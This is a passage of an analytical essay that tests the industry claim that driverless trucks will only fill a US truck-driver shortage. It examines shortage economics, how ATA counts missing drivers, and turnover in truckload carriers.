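# Does AI Automation Fill Labor Shortages or Replace Workers? Testing the Claim on Trucking

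## The claim and the trucking industry

Companies that sell or buy labor-saving machines often say the machines will do only the jobs employers cannot fill, so nobody will lose work to them. The argument also comes up in manufacturing and health care, but its best-documented case is long-distance trucking in the United States. Trucking companies there have reported a driver shortage for more than twenty years, though labor economists have disputed it. Several firms now haul paid freight in self-driving trucks. The developers are aiming for Level 4 automation, in which a truck travels with no one aboard, but only on the roads and in the conditions its makers have prepared it for.

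Aurora, a Pittsburgh company whose trucks run across the southern states, makes the usual version of the claim. *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), a set of slides by its government-relations director for California's transportation commission, lists a need for 1.2 million additional drivers over ten years and annual turnover above 90 percent at large fleets. Turnover is the number of drivers who leave a company in a year, including those who go straight to a competitor, as a share of its drivers. Ezzy proposed software as a "stable driver supply." Aurora's paid message on the news site Axios, *The link between autonomous trucks and your grocery bill*, adds an estimate from the American Trucking Associations, the carriers' main trade body, that the country was 60,000 to 80,000 drivers short in 2025.

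Aurora's *What do self-driving vehicles mean for jobs and the economy?* (2023) also assigns self-driving trucks the routes that "many human drivers find undesirable" and leaves people the shorter trips that get them home. In Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the head of Hirschbach Motor Lines, a customer, similarly expects the trucks to take the "lengthier, less desirable routes".

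Torc, a developer owned by the truck maker Daimler, puts more weight on growth. Its *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* cites a forecast that truck tonnage will rise by about a quarter between 2024 and 2035, and concludes that automation will "augment and improve, not replace," the workforce. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' lobby, combines the two points. Its chief executive told the Senate in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) that driverless trucks would fill "workforce gaps" while freight grew by half between 2020 and 2050. Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026) reports that he also promised at the hearing that anyone who drives a truck today and wants to retire as a truck driver will be able to.

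Chris Spear, who heads the American Trucking Associations, ties the promise that automation will fill vacancies rather than replace drivers to the driver shortage. He told a House hearing in 2023 that without a shortage, "we would be having a discussion about people losing their jobs". The remark appears in FreightWaves' *Truck driver jobs at center of House hearing on automation*.

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union of 1.3 million members, rejects both the claim of a shortage and the inference drawn from it. Its president, Sean O'Brien, told a Senate subcommittee that carriers keep losing drivers because of low wages, exploitative contracts and predatory truck leases (*Testimony of Sean M. O'Brien*, 2025). He noted that states issued an average of 50,000 commercial licenses a month in 2021, yet carriers that haul full trailers reported turnover of 80 to 90 percent. Turnover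 was 10 to 15 percent at carriers that combine small shipments and have Teamsters contracts. O'Brien conceded that the two kinds of job differ a good deal, so the union contract does not explain the whole gap in turnover. He called talk of a shortage "little more than a pretext" for longer hours, heavier trucks and weaker labor law.

His colleague Scandaglia (2026) argued in *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* that carriers want driverless trucks chiefly to eliminate labor costs, and that it is not credible that they would then "only seek to automate small segments of the industry". He also doubted that any new jobs would match the old ones in number, pay or benefits. In spoken answers quoted in Land Line's *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?* (2026), he acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of people would not lose their jobs next week, but he worried about what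 employers would do once the technology was good enough. The consulting firm McKinsey has estimated that each mile could cost up to 42 percent less to run without a driver, as reported in Axios' *Driverless trucks are rolling in Texas, ushering in new era*.

The Teamsters' California branch sued in August 2026 over state rules that allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks. In announcing the suit, the Teamsters (2026) called the trucks "an existential threat" to their members' livelihoods and attacked the state's assumption that the rules would eliminate no jobs. Their complaint, which the Missoula Current quotes, says that more than 200,000 California drivers could eventually lose their work. That is roughly a tenth of the country's heavy-truck drivers, so the union seems to have counted nearly every one in the state, including local drivers, and the figure is better read as an upper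 limit than as a forecast. The union wants a human operator in every cab, which the Teamsters (2025) also urged on Texas lawmakers. That requirement would cancel most of the savings from driverless trucks.

Both sides have money at stake, so neither is a neutral source on whether drivers are scarce. Their statements are more useful for showing what each side would have to prove.

### Four premises

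The claim that automation fills empty jobs and replaces no one needs four things to be true:

1. There are more posts than willing, qualified workers at current pay.
2. Better pay and conditions would not close the gap in a reasonable time.
3. The machines will do no more work than the gap.
4. People already in the job will keep their work, their hours and their bargaining power.

Nearly all the figures that Aurora, Torc and Farrah offer bear on premise 1, or on how large the gap might become. Yet premise 1 can be true and the conclusion false, as an invented carrier shows:

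A carrier might have work for 100 drivers but find only 90 at the wage it pays, leaving ten jobs unfilled. If it then buys machines that do the work of 40 drivers, it needs only 60 people and lays off 30.

The shortage was real, but it left room for machines to do only ten drivers' worth of work without replacing anyone. The conclusion could still hold if freight grew. If the carrier's freight rose by 30 percent while the machines arrived, it would need 130 drivers' worth of work and could keep all 90 of its drivers. This is why the industry cites freight forecasts so often, and why the speed of adoption matters as much as the size of the shortage. In its paid message, Aurora says the industry could expand to 170,000 driverless trucks by 2035, more than twice the driver shortage it reports for 2025. Premise 3 would then depend mostly on future growth in freight.

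Premise 2 matters for a different reason. Whether anyone will take a job depends on the wage. Suppose that a raise of a few dollars an hour would have brought in the ten missing drivers. A carrier that buys machines for those ten posts instead dismisses nobody, but the machines replace ten people who would have come, and the other 90 drivers lose a raise they would probably have shared.

Premise 4 can fail even when the machines do exactly the work of the ten empty posts. The other ninety workers keep their jobs but lose the advantage of having an employer who is desperate for ten more. Their work may also change. FreightWaves reported that at the 2023 hearing, Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate to the House, cited academic studies which found that short-haul jobs would not make up for the long-haul ones in either number or quality. Not all drivers dislike long routes,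 either. Mike Bradshaw, a Teamsters member in Texas who sometimes hauls cars for thousands of miles on union pay, says in NPR's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* that he looks for long runs.

In the same broadcast, Aurora's president, Ossa Fisher, made the industry's frankest statement on premises 3 and 4. She told drivers that their services would be in demand "until the day you choose to retire". She also said that Aurora was focusing on long routes for business reasons, not because of a technical limit. Eventually, she said, "I think we'll automate most things", but she declined to give a timeline. Her assurance to drivers and her prediction are compatible if automation comes no faster than drivers retire.

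### The structure of American trucking

The number of workers the argument affects depends on which part of the industry is considered. The United States has about 2.07 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks, according to Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (2026). *Statement of Chris Spear* (Spear, 2026) gives a larger figure of 3.6 million professional drivers, which includes drivers of every kind of truck.

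Truckload carriers haul full trailers from one point to another for customers, usually on irregular routes, so a driver may not know on Monday where Thursday's load will go. Less-than-truckload carriers combine small shipments from many customers at a terminal and run the trailers to other terminals on a regular schedule. Truckload carriers move 85 to 90 percent of for-hire freight volume. Some companies carry their own goods in private fleets, which are outside the for-hire market. Walmart and PepsiCo, for example, each have more than 11,000 tractors. The American Trucking Associations estimates that private fleets' revenue is about equal to that of the two for-hire segments combined.

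The shortage complaint comes mainly from the long-distance truckload segment, which employs a minority of drivers. Torc's sheet puts the number of long-haul drivers of all kinds at about 400,000. *Driverless?*, sociologist Steve Viscelli's study for the University of California, Berkeley, uses a narrower category, identifying about 294,000 non-specialized long-distance jobs that self-driving trucks are most likely to eliminate. Of these, 211,000 have moderate wages, poor conditions and high turnover, and fit Aurora's description of work that people avoid. The other 83,000 are among the best jobs in trucking. A computer that can drive from one highway exit to another can do both kinds of job, and a carrier saves more by replacing a better-paid driver, so automation may not be limited to unwanted work.

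Truckload came to dominate after deregulation. From 1935 to 1980, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission decided who could enter the business, licensed routes and set minimum prices. Large unionized less-than-truckload companies grew under these rules, and by the 1950s the Teamsters had organized about 90 percent of long-haul trucking. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened the market. A newcomer with one tractor could not build a network of terminals but could haul a full trailer, so most of the new firms went into truckload. The number of interstate carriers has grown from fewer than 20,000 in 1980 to more than 580,000 now, and over 90 percent of them have fewer than ten trucks. Phenomenal World puts union membership across transportation and warehousing at 13 to 14 percent.

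This bears on premise 2. A truckload carrier that raises wages on its own has to recover the cost from customers, who can switch to thousands of rivals. Each firm may therefore be unable to afford the wages that would attract more drivers, and see this as a shortage, even if the industry as a whole could afford them.

Long-distance truckload carriers generally pay by the mile. At an illustrative 60 cents a mile, a driver who covers 500 miles earns $300 whether the day took nine hours or fourteen, and much of the difference may be time spent waiting at a warehouse. Federal safety rules also limit drivers to eleven hours of driving within a fourteen-hour working day, followed by ten hours off, whereas software does not need rest. When Aurora was planning to have just over 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, it told its shareholders that it expected each one to cover more than twice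 the usual distance. One driverless truck may therefore do the work of two drivers, so for premise 3, the gap should be compared with the amount of work driverless trucks do rather than the number of trucks.

Tractor-trailer drivers need a commercial driver's license, which states issue under federal standards, and must be at least 21 to drive across state lines. Applicants take a course from a federally registered provider and pass a skills test. Federal rules set no minimum training hours. A full-time course commonly lasts weeks, and new drivers then usually spend several more weeks on the road with a trainer. People can therefore enter trucking in response to a pay rise without the years of schooling that can delay entry into an occupation such as radiology.

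Since 2025 the federal government has reduced the supply of licensed drivers. Stricter enforcement of an English-language requirement took almost 10,000 drivers off the road by the end of that year, and a March 2026 rule will disqualify an estimated 97 percent of the 200,000 people who hold licenses issued to foreign nationals. J.B. Hunt, one of the largest carriers, expects the two measures to remove between 214,000 and 437,000 license holders over two or three years. By September, *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) was describing a new labor shortage, with driver pay rising and carriers turning down more loads. Fong thought the shortage made driverless trucks more appealing. Spear had also spoken of a shortage in 2023, but the market was then losing freight rather than losing drivers to regulation, and for-hire trucking revenue fell by 11.2 percent that year.

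## What a labor shortage is and how the driver shortage is counted

The word "shortage" has at least five meanings, which is why Spear in 2023 and Fong in 2026 could both speak of a driver shortage in very different markets. Premise 1 of the industry's argument, that there are more jobs than willing and qualified workers at current pay, is true under only some of these meanings. Premise 2 also depends on the meaning, because higher pay would end some shortages within months and hardly affect others.

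### What the word can mean

Economists usually define a labor shortage as excess demand for workers at the going wage. In *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, Veneri (1999), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, described employers trying to hire more people than are qualified, available and willing to work at the prevailing pay. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, add that the gap must last and that it is specific to a place, time and set of working conditions.

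Suppose carriers in one region want 1,000 drivers at $30 an hour, but only 900 people are willing to do the job at that wage. The carriers are 100 drivers short. At $32 an hour, some freight is no longer worth hauling, so the carriers want only 960 drivers, and 960 people are willing to do the job, which ends the shortage. A shortage figure therefore means little unless the wage is given too.

In *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) considered whether a legal limit on pay or a very slow response from workers might keep such a gap open for years in long-distance truckload trucking. No law caps drivers' pay, and most courses for the license take six or seven weeks of full-time study. One at a Minnesota community college cost $6,000 in 2022. The researchers would therefore expect the supply of drivers to catch up within months.

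Short gaps are harder to classify. Every labor market has some vacancies, and Barnow and colleagues found no precise line between a shortage and a tight market, in which hiring is slow or costly but better pay still brings in more workers. Veneri observed that employers used to a certain caliber of applicant often report a shortage when they have to settle for someone who is qualified but less than ideal.

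David Blank and George Stigler studied engineers and scientists in the 1950s, when many Americans thought the country had too few of them. As Veneri explains their definition, a shortage exists when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent pay levels. Employers then bid against one another, and pay in the occupation rises relative to pay elsewhere. Blank and Stigler proposed this rise as a sign of shortage that outsiders could check.

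Fast growth in an occupation does not prove a shortage. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *A General View of the Technological Professions*, calculated that the number of engineers and chemists grew 17 times as fast as the American labor force between 1870 and 1950. But they found that engineers' pay had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers, according to a summary in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. By their test, employers who complained of a shortage of engineers were either wrong or using the word in a different sense.

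They might have used "shortage" to mean an unmet social need. A government may decide that classes should have no more than 20 pupils, or that a county needs one doctor for every thousand people, and then count how many teachers or doctors it lacks. There may be no unfilled jobs, because nobody has the money to create them. Blank and Stigler listed this as a common use of the word. It is a legitimate thing to measure, but the result depends on the chosen goal, and such a shortage may not affect pay or vacancies.

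### How a shortage can last while pay rises

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied the same engineers and explained how employers could be right to complain of a shortage for years at a time. Pay rises in response to a shortage, but demand for workers rises too, so pay stays below the level that would end the shortage. They called this a dynamic shortage.

The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *w* be hourly pay and *X* the number of missing workers. At any given wage, employers want *g* more workers each year than they did the year before. Every extra dollar of pay brings in *b* more workers and makes employers want *d* fewer. The shortage therefore grows by *g* a year and shrinks by *b* + *d* for each dollar that pay goes up:

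d*X*/d*t* = *g* − (*b* + *d*) × d*w*/d*t*

Employers raise pay faster when they are missing more people. If each missing worker adds *k* dollars an hour to the yearly raise, then

d*w*/d*t* = *kX*

and substituting this into the line above gives

d*X*/d*t* = *g* − *k*(*b* + *d*)*X*

The shortage stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

*X* = *g* / (*k*(*b* + *d*))

Pay is then rising by *kX*, or *g*/(*b* + *d*), every year.

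Suppose demand grows by 10,000 workers a year, hourly pay rises each year by $0.00005 for every missing worker, and each $1 increase in hourly pay closes a gap of 40,000 workers. Then *k*(*b* + *d*) is 2, and the lasting shortage is 10,000 divided by 2, or 5,000 workers. At that shortage, hourly pay rises by 5,000 times $0.00005, or 25 cents, each year. This closes a gap of 10,000 workers, matching the year's growth in demand. A market that began in balance would be short about 4,300 workers after one year and 4,900 after two, and the shortage would then stay close to 5,000 for as long as demand kept growing at that rate.

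*k* depends on how quickly firms notice a shortage, decide on a raise and advertise it, and how quickly workers hear of it and move. If firms reacted half as fast, the lasting shortage would double to 10,000, but pay would still rise by 25 cents a year. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, proved that the same holds for many connected labor markets. The shortage in each climbs toward a fixed limit, and pay ends up rising at a steady rate that does not depend on how quickly anybody reacts.

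Pay data can test for a lasting shortage of the Arrow-Capron kind, because such a shortage must come with steadily rising pay. Since workers choose among occupations, pay should also rise relative to pay in similar jobs. If pay has been flat for a decade, something else is keeping the jobs empty. Rising pay does not prove a dynamic shortage, however, because growing demand would raise pay by the same 25 cents a year even if firms reacted instantly and there were no shortage.

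The formula also shows how far pay lags behind the level that would fill every post. In the example, pay rises by 25 cents a year and is always 12.5 cents below that level, so it lags by six months. In general, the lag in years is the shortage divided by the yearly growth in demand. If the shortage held steady at 80,000 drivers while demand grew by 10,000 a year, pay would be eight years behind. If demand grew by 40,000 a year, pay would be two years behind, which is still a long time for a job that people can train for in weeks.

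Burks and colleagues looked for the steady growth in demand that the theory requires. Nobody can observe demand for drivers directly, so they used the spot rate, the price of moving a load at short notice, which jumps when trucks are scarce. Between 2007 and 2018, the spot rate rose and fell repeatedly. Contract rates, which change more slowly, followed it, and carriers added trucks and drivers some months after each rise. Truckload pay, as far as it can be isolated in the available data, has mostly trailed pay in home building since about 2000. They concluded that the truckload sector had several brief shortages, which ordinary market adjustment ended, and found no convincing evidence of a long one.

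### Vacancies an employer chooses to leave open

Jobs can also stay vacant for years without pay rising if employers would rather leave them vacant than pay enough to fill them. This can happen when an employer has some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony. Such an employer has to pay more to attract more people, and usually has to give its existing staff the same raise, whereas an employer without this power can hire as many people as it likes at the market rate and nobody below it. Veneri notes that one reason employers are reluctant to raise pay is that they want to avoid trouble with experienced workers, who would earn no more than recruits unless they got a raise too.

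Suppose the carrier with 90 drivers and work for 100 pays $30 an hour, and an hour of a driver's work brings in $39 after fuel and other costs. The carrier makes $9 an hour on each driver, or $810 on all 90. It would hire ten more at $30 and make another $90 an hour. But if it had to raise everyone's pay to $31 to attract them, it would make $8 an hour on each of 100 drivers, or $800 in total. That is $10 an hour less than it makes now, so it keeps advertising at $30, and its managers sincerely say they cannot find drivers.

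Avery Vise, an analyst at the freight forecaster FTR, made a similar point in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (Lockridge, 2019). He said carriers typically do not pay enough to fill every seat, partly because they fear having to cut pay later. The industry "could eliminate a driver shortage by paying more", but doing so would reduce its profits except in boom periods such as 2018.

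An employer can have some monopsony power, meaning power over wages, without being the only employer in a market. Trucking has thousands of competing firms, and drivers at large truckload carriers quit readily. But Burks and colleagues note that new drivers know much less than carriers about what the job is like, and that experienced drivers face costs when they change companies. A carrier that pays slightly less than its rivals therefore keeps most of its drivers for a while, and one that pays slightly more does not attract everybody. Burks and colleagues do not go so far as to call their own model one of monopsony, and carriers' power over wages may well be modest.

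The carrier wants ten more people at the going wage, so premise 1 is true of these vacancies. But premise 2 is false, because raising pay by a dollar an hour would fill them.

### Slow training and fixed pay

Nurses take years to train. If hospitals raise pay today, some former nurses may come back and some part-timers may work longer hours, but most of the additional nurses will arrive years later. In the algebra, *b* is small at first and grows with time. A shortage can therefore last for years even though pay is rising as it should. If nursing schools have no spare places, higher pay may produce more applicants without producing more nurses. In the meantime, employers find other ways to cope. Veneri reports that during a shortage in the late 1980s, hospitals asked nurses to work more overtime and gave some of their work to aides.

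Employers can also adjust to a shortage by seeking fewer workers. Industry representatives told Barnow and colleagues that pharmacists, who also train for years, had been in short supply when grocery stores added pharmacies and drugstores extended their hours. As pay rose and jobs stayed hard to fill, demand for pharmacists fell. By the time of the interviews, during the severe recession that began in 2007, nobody reported a shortage.

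The theory is harder to apply when pay is publicly set. Many school systems pay all teachers on one scale, so they cannot offer more to a mathematics graduate whom a bank or software company also wants. If pay cannot move at all, *k* is zero, the formula sets no limit on the shortage, and the shortage grows by *g* every year without appearing in the wage data. Teachers earned 3 percent less than the average American worker in January 2018 and 8 percent less in October 2023, according to ADP Research's *With teachers, the law of supply and demand isn’t working*. That decline would be evidence against a teacher shortage by Blank and Stigler's test, but a fixed budget explains it equally well, which is why Barnow and colleagues exempt occupations whose pay the market does not set.

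Some economists doubted that pay was a good guide to shortages even in private industry. In the 1960s Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel studied six skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St. Louis. They found that employers and training institutions responded slowly and that relative wages played only a minor part, so they advised against using wages as the sole measure. Veneri's attempt to combine several signs of a shortage supports their caution. She screened 68 occupations for fast job growth, fast pay growth and low unemployment between 1992 and 1997, and seven met all three criteria. One was special education teachers, whose earnings rose 24 percent, compared with 13 percent for all workers, and school districts did report a shortage of them. She found no reports of a shortage in the other six, which included purchasing agents and marketing managers.

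The pay test is fairer to truck driving than to nursing or teaching, because drivers don't need long training and their pay isn't publicly set. It still works best alongside other evidence, such as recruitment bonuses, overtime and relaxed hiring standards. Barnow and colleagues also list buying labor-saving machines among the things employers do when they are short of workers. But a firm may equally buy them because labor is expensive, so buying a driverless truck does not show that the firm had a shortage.

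### How the trucking associations count missing drivers

No one counts the truck driver vacancies that have stayed open unusually long, which would be the most direct evidence of a shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes vacancies by industry, but it groups trucking with shops, wholesalers and power companies. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) calculates its shortage figure instead of counting vacancies.

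*ATA*, an article in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (Cullen, 2021), reports that Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations, described the shortage figure as the difference between the number of drivers in the market and the "optimal number" that freight demand called for. This definition does not include a wage, so the figure does not measure excess demand at the going wage, which is what economists mean by a shortage. It looks more like a measure of social need, where the goal is to move all the expected freight.

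ATA does not routinely publish its full method, so Burks and colleagues pieced it together from a detailed study that the consulting firm Global Insight prepared for ATA in 2005 and from shorter descriptions in ATA's later reports. To estimate supply, the consultants divided the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, calculated the share of each group that drove heavy trucks, and applied those shares to forecasts of each group's size. In one version, they extended the trend in each share since 1994 in a straight line to 2014. They estimated demand for drivers with a model of the national economy. The shortage was demand minus supply.

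The method assumes that the share of middle-aged men who drive trucks stays the same. Suppose, for example, that a country has 10 million middle-aged men, 4 percent of them drive trucks, and moving its freight takes exactly those 400,000 drivers. Ten years later, the group has shrunk to 9 million and moving the freight takes 440,000 drivers. At 4 percent, only 360,000 of the men drive trucks, so the forecast shortage is 80,000. There would be no shortage if 49 men in every thousand drove trucks instead of 40, and whether that many would depends mostly on what trucking paid compared with their other options.

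Carriers can still use such a projection to estimate roughly how many people they will have to attract from outside their usual sources. Global Insight recognized the limits of its projection and said that without "substantial market adjustments", the country would be 111,000 drivers short in 2014. It also noted that drivers' weekly earnings had fallen behind those of construction workers and would have to recover.

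### What happened to the forecasts

In 2014 carriers were complaining of a shortage, and spot rates had risen. But Burks and colleagues found that the market was adjusting largely as standard economics predicts. Truckload pay rose, carriers recruited from groups that had not supplied many drivers before, and their profits held up well. By 2016 the trade press was describing a sluggish market. Costello's own estimate for 2017 was a shortage of 50,000 drivers, less than half of what the 2005 study had projected for 2014. FreightWaves' *ATA's Costello projects out the driver shortage, and it's a big number* reports that he also acknowledged a surplus of drivers in 2009 and 2010.

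None of this strictly refutes the 2005 projection, because the adjustments it assumed would not happen did happen, and a deep recession in 2008 and 2009 cut demand for freight. But it is a reason not to use such projections as evidence that adjustment will fail.

ATA's later estimates rose until 2021. Cullen (2019), in *ATA*, and Lockridge (2022), in *ATA*, reported two of them for the same magazine.

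| Announced | Missing drivers at the time | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50,000 (for 2017) | 175,000 by 2026 | FreightWaves |
| 2019 | 60,800 (end of 2018) | just over 100,000 within five years; 160,000 by 2028 | Cullen |
| 2021 | 80,000 | 160,000 by 2030 | Cullen |
| 2022 | 78,000 | none reported | Lockridge |

In each forecast, the very large shortage was still eight or nine years away. Costello said in 2021 that the estimate of the current shortage had fallen in 2019 and again in 2020 before it shot up. The estimate shrank when freight was weak and jumped when people ordered more goods, so it followed the freight cycle instead of growing steadily as a dynamic shortage would.

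In the fall of 2025 ATA stopped defending its numbers. Costello told its annual conference that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number". Spear said, "We don't lack people with CDLs" (commercial driver's licenses). Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025) quotes both men. Overdrive, which is a magazine for independent truckers and had long disputed the shortage, also reported that ATA had acknowledged excess capacity in the market. The driver shortage was not among trucking's top concerns in an annual industry survey, for the first time in the survey's 21 years.

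Aurora's paid message nevertheless attributes a shortage estimate for 2025 to ATA. According to Matrack, a company that sells tracking equipment to fleets, the newest figure on ATA's page as of July 2026 was 78,800, and it was for 2022. Matrack also could not trace an estimate of 82,000 for 2026, which circulates on recruiting and dispatch websites, to any ATA document. Matrack's blog is a weak source, but its account is consistent with what Costello and Spear were saying in public.

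Drivers became harder to find in 2026. ACT Research, another forecaster, publishes an index of driver availability in which a reading below 50 means that supply is shrinking. The index fell from 55 in December to 30 in March, according to FleetOwner's *Driver shortage reemerges as fleets face fewer than 20,000 build slots*. In October Costello called the recovery in freight rates "all supply driven". Lockridge (2026), in *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different*, reports that truckload volumes had been flat through August, about 8.6 percent below their 2022 peak, and that fewer trucks and drivers were competing for the loads.

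Removing licenses reduces the supply of drivers and can create a real shortage at the going wage in the short run. If demand is steady and 100,000 drivers suddenly leave, the shortage starts at 100,000. With the invented numbers used earlier, it would fall to about 13,500 after a year and under 2,000 after two, and pay would end up $2.50 an hour higher. Actual carriers and drivers may react more slowly. If the government removes licenses gradually over two or three years, the effect is like growing demand for as long as the removals continue. But a shortage with this cause needs continuing removals to persist, and the cause differs from the aging workforce that ATA used to emphasize.

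### The case for ATA's figures

Costello gave his fullest defense in 2019, after Burks and the economist Kristen Monaco published an analysis showing that the market for truck drivers as a whole worked about as well as any other blue-collar market. He replied that ATA had only ever claimed a shortage of long-distance truckload drivers, not of all truck drivers. Burks and Monaco admitted that their data could not isolate the long-distance truckload group. A year earlier, Costello had argued that a shortage of 50,000 is trivial against 3.5 million truck drivers but serious against the half million or so who drive long distances for hire.

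The complaint was fair, and Burks and his later colleagues accepted it. In their 2023 study, they focused on long-distance truckload, which they estimate employs 16 to 20 percent of heavy-truck drivers, depending on how much specialized freight is included. They agreed that this segment has its own problem, but identified it as turnover. They still had to rely on pay data that mix drivers with other employees, so their evidence against a lasting shortage is good but not conclusive.

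Costello's other main point was that carriers need *qualified* drivers. They had plenty of applicants, he said, but some had to reject 90 percent of them for failing at least one requirement, such as the minimum age, a drug test or a clean driving record. This fits the ordinary definition of a shortage, which counts only people who can do the job. The law sets some of these requirements, and few people would want carriers to ignore the others.

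Yet pay still has to rise when requirements are strict. If only one applicant in ten qualifies, each extra dollar of pay brings in fewer drivers a carrier can hire. This makes *b* smaller in the algebra, which makes both the lasting shortage and the yearly raise larger. So if safe, licensed drivers had been persistently scarce, their pay should have risen faster than pay in an occupation that almost anyone can enter.

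Costello did point to rising pay, which he took in 2019 as a sign of a "systemic issue" in truckload hiring. In 2021 he said that pay was going up at five times its historical average. Both remarks came during or just after strong freight markets, when a brief shortage would look much like a healthy market adjustment. He also argued that higher pay alone would not solve the problem, because some drivers would use it to work fewer hours. Some surely would, but a raise would still increase total hours unless the hours they gave up outweighed those worked by everyone the raise attracted. According to Overdrive's *Why trucking’s labor market isn’t really ‘broken’* (2019), Burks and Monaco found that higher earnings brought people into trucking, especially people willing to work long weeks for more money.

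### Job openings are not a shortage

Developers of driverless trucks also cite a much larger number, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Torc tells drivers that demand for them will increase through 2033, "with over 240,000 jobs becoming available each year". This makes the need for drivers seem enormous compared with ATA's forecast shortage of 160,000.

Most of these openings come from people leaving the occupation. The openings would total 2.4 million over ten years, so if they were all new jobs, the occupation would more than double from its current 2.07 million heavy-truck drivers. An occupation of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year to retirement and other work has 100 openings a year, even if it never grows and employers fill each opening within a week. If employers cut 20 jobs a year, it still has 80 openings a year while it shrinks.

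The Bureau makes such projections for every occupation, and Burks and colleagues note that it does not then declare long-term shortages. In a note on how to recognize shortages, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) also warned that "just because employers have vacancies does not mean a shortage exists".

ATA's own hiring forecasts need the same care. In 2021 Costello said that trucking would have to recruit nearly a million people over the next decade, both to replace drivers who would retire, quit or lose their jobs and to keep up with growth in freight. The 1.2 million "additional" drivers on Ezzy's slide appear to be the same kind of figure, since Matrack describes the 1.2 million in circulation as ten years of hiring, mostly to replace people who leave.

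Whether or not drivers are scarce, a carrier can give a departing driver's work to a machine without dismissing anyone, so job openings affect how fast automation can spread before layoffs begin.

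## Why high turnover looks like a shortage

A driver who leaves one trucking company for another also creates a job opening. The first company has an idle truck, has to pay to recruit a replacement, and may have to turn down a load, even though the country has as many drivers as before. Long-distance truckload carriers lose drivers all the time, and Burks and colleagues think this turnover is the main reason their managers believe drivers are scarce.

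### Leaving a carrier and leaving the occupation

Suppose two carriers have 100 drivers each, and during the year 90 drivers move from each carrier to the other. Both report turnover of 90 percent, but nobody has left trucking. If the same 180 people had retired or gone into construction, the carriers would still report 90 percent, but they would have to find 180 new drivers outside the industry. A turnover rate does not distinguish moves between carriers from departures from the occupation, which economists call occupational exit.

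The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections give a rough idea of how many departing drivers leave the occupation. Burks and colleagues estimate that about 313,000 drivers work for general-freight carriers in long-distance truckload. At 90 percent turnover, those carriers lose about 280,000 drivers a year. Yet the Bureau expects only about 240,000 openings a year, including those from growth, for all 2.07 million heavy-truck drivers. That implies an average of about 12 percent of drivers leaving the occupation each year. The rate for truckload drivers is probably higher, and the projections may miss people who try trucking for a few months and give up. Even so, most departures from truckload carriers must be moves to other driving jobs.

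The OOIDA Foundation is the research arm of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks. The foundation's *The Churn* (2025) comes to the same conclusion and compares the truckload market to a game of musical chairs. Transport Topics' *Trucking Turnover Risk Rises With Freight Rebound* reports that a record 58.1 percent of drivers surveyed in spring 2026 were looking for a new truck-driving job, up from 46.8 percent a year earlier.

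A carrier with 100 seats can have 90 percent turnover even if 60 of its drivers stay all year. The other 40 seats only have to change hands a little more than twice each to produce 90 departures. *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) found a similar pattern in the records of the truckload carrier J.B. Hunt. Half the drivers appeared in 26 months of data for five months or less, and 5 percent appeared throughout. Some of the short spells belong to drivers who joined near the end, but the researchers concluded that the company had at least two groups of drivers, one that soon left and one that stayed.

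New drivers are the most likely to leave. The OOIDA Foundation cites polling of recently hired drivers in which more than 30 percent left their carrier within three months and fewer than 40 percent stayed a year. Burks and colleagues cite research on one carrier that trained beginners, where only 35 percent completed the year of driving that would have made their training free.

### Turnover rates since 1996

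ATA has surveyed its members about turnover for decades, and the National Private Truck Council does the same for private fleets. Burks and colleagues averaged the published rates. In the table, linehaul drivers are those who drive between a less-than-truckload carrier's terminals.

| Drivers | Average yearly turnover | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Truckload carriers with revenue of $30 million or more | 92.7% | 1996–2023 |
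| Smaller truckload carriers | 77.6% | 1996–2023 |
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | 11.8% | 2000–2022 |
| Private fleets | 15.0% | 2005–2022 |

All four groups include people who drive long distances, so distance alone cannot explain the gap. Linehaul and private-fleet drivers also work long weeks, but their routes are more regular, so they know better when they will be home. Recruiting firms that serve truckload carriers generally list pay and time at home as the top two reasons drivers quit. Long unpaid waits make pay harder to predict.

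Turnover rises and falls with the economy. At large truckload carriers, it fell to 39 percent in early 2010, when other blue-collar jobs were very hard to find. Costello has acknowledged that there was a surplus of drivers at the time, yet these carriers were still losing drivers more than twice as fast as private fleets do in an average year. By the second quarter of 2012, turnover at large truckload carriers was back at 106 percent.

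More recent figures are harder to compare. *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026) gives average turnover of 44.2 percent at for-hire carriers and 17.1 percent at private fleets. The for-hire average presumably includes both truckload and less-than-truckload carriers, so it does not show that truckload turnover has halved.

The surveys cover only members of two trade associations who chose to answer, and nobody can establish that those firms represent the industry. Carriers with high turnover might not reply, or those with low turnover might be especially keen to. The exact averages are therefore unreliable. But the truckload rate is more than six times the private-fleet rate, and a gap that large has lasted through booms and recessions. It would be hard to explain that gap by which firms chose to answer.

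### How turnover empties seats

The number of trucks without a driver on an average day depends on how often drivers leave and how long the carrier takes to replace each one:

empty seats = seats × yearly turnover × weeks to refill a seat / 52

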